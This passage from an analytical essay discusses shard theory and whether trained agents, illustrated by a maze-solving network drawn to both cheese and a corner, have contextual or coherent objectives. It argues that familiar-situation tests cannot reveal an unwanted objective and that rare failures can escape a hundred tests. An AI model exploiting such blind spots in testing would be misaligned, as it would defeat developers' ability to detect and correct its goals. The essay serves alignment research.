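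Identifying the objective is the harder step. Tests in familiar situations can't identify it, because an agent with any objective that earned full reward in training would pass them. This is true under both descriptions, but they differ in what a few unfamiliar tests can add. If the mouse had fixed values, a researcher could estimate its threshold from a modest number of new mazes and then rely on that estimate in the rest. If its influences are contextual, the researcher has to vary every feature that affects their strength, including features nobody has thought of.

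Under the contextual description, the agent may fail only in some mazes. The fifth network gets the cheese in most unfamiliar mazes, which is better than a mouse that never goes for it. Whether partial failure is safer depends on how much harm one failure does. If an unwanted influence determines the agent's behavior in 1% of situations, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that a hundred independent tests will never reveal it, and the developers may release the agent with more confidence than they would one that failed often.

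The remaining hope, that people can correct one influence without disturbing the others, assumes that the influences are separate inside the network. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes a "one-big-circuit" perspective that would rule this out. On this view, the circuits are so tightly coupled that nobody can meaningfully divide them into shards, and each reward slightly changes the probability of every option by modifying the whole network. The essay treats the choice between this view and shard theory as an empirical question.

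The maze edits are evidence against the most extreme form of coupling, since the mouse can still navigate after losing its attraction to cheese. But a designer would want to weaken the mouse's attraction to the corner and keep its attraction to cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector failed to do that. Betley's edit to the "go up" channel came closer, but it also made the mouse miss some cheese it would otherwise have reached.

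Forecaster B assigned 12% to separable aims, counting only edits that did more than change where the network perceives the cheese. Most of the successful edits may have changed only that. So although the mouse is easy to redirect, there is little evidence yet that anyone can repair one of its motivations without affecting the others.

### Whether capable agents become coherent

All of this may matter less if contextual influences are a feature of weak agents. In a June 2023 episode of AXRP, guest Quintin Pope discussed whether superhuman AI will coherently optimize a utility function or have a mixture of contextually activated desires. The reader who wanted to test a stronger maze agent expected coherence. In the discussion below Grietzer's analysis, that reader predicted that for agents at or even below human-level ability, shards would predict behaviour less well than treating the agents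 as consequentialists, which choose actions for their expected results.

One reason to expect this is that conflicting motivations waste effort. A mouse that sets off for the corner and then turns back for the cheese takes longer than one that decides at the fork, so training that penalizes delay should favour deciding at the fork. An agent that can reason about its own behaviour might also notice such conflicts and resolve them.

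Turner disagreed and offered to bet. He thought a consequentialist description predicted even GPT-4's behavior poorly and a shard description predicted it well, and he said the same of people. People are the better example because they are capable and often want different things in different settings. But he gave no measurements for either claim, and later systems have far surpassed GPT-4, which dates from early 2023. His earlier point that agents can plan with contextual goals is stronger.

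The argument from wasted effort also has a gap, because training removes only the conflicts that reduce reward in the situations it covers. The mouse's training barely penalized short detours and never made it choose between the corner and cheese on the far side of the maze. A more capable agent could resolve every conflict it met in training and still have others that appear only in new situations.

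If a capable agent did become coherent, its final objective would depend on how it settled the conflicts between its earlier influences. The fifth network might end up always going for the cheese, always going for the corner, or trading the two off at a fixed rate, and we can't tell which from its present choices.
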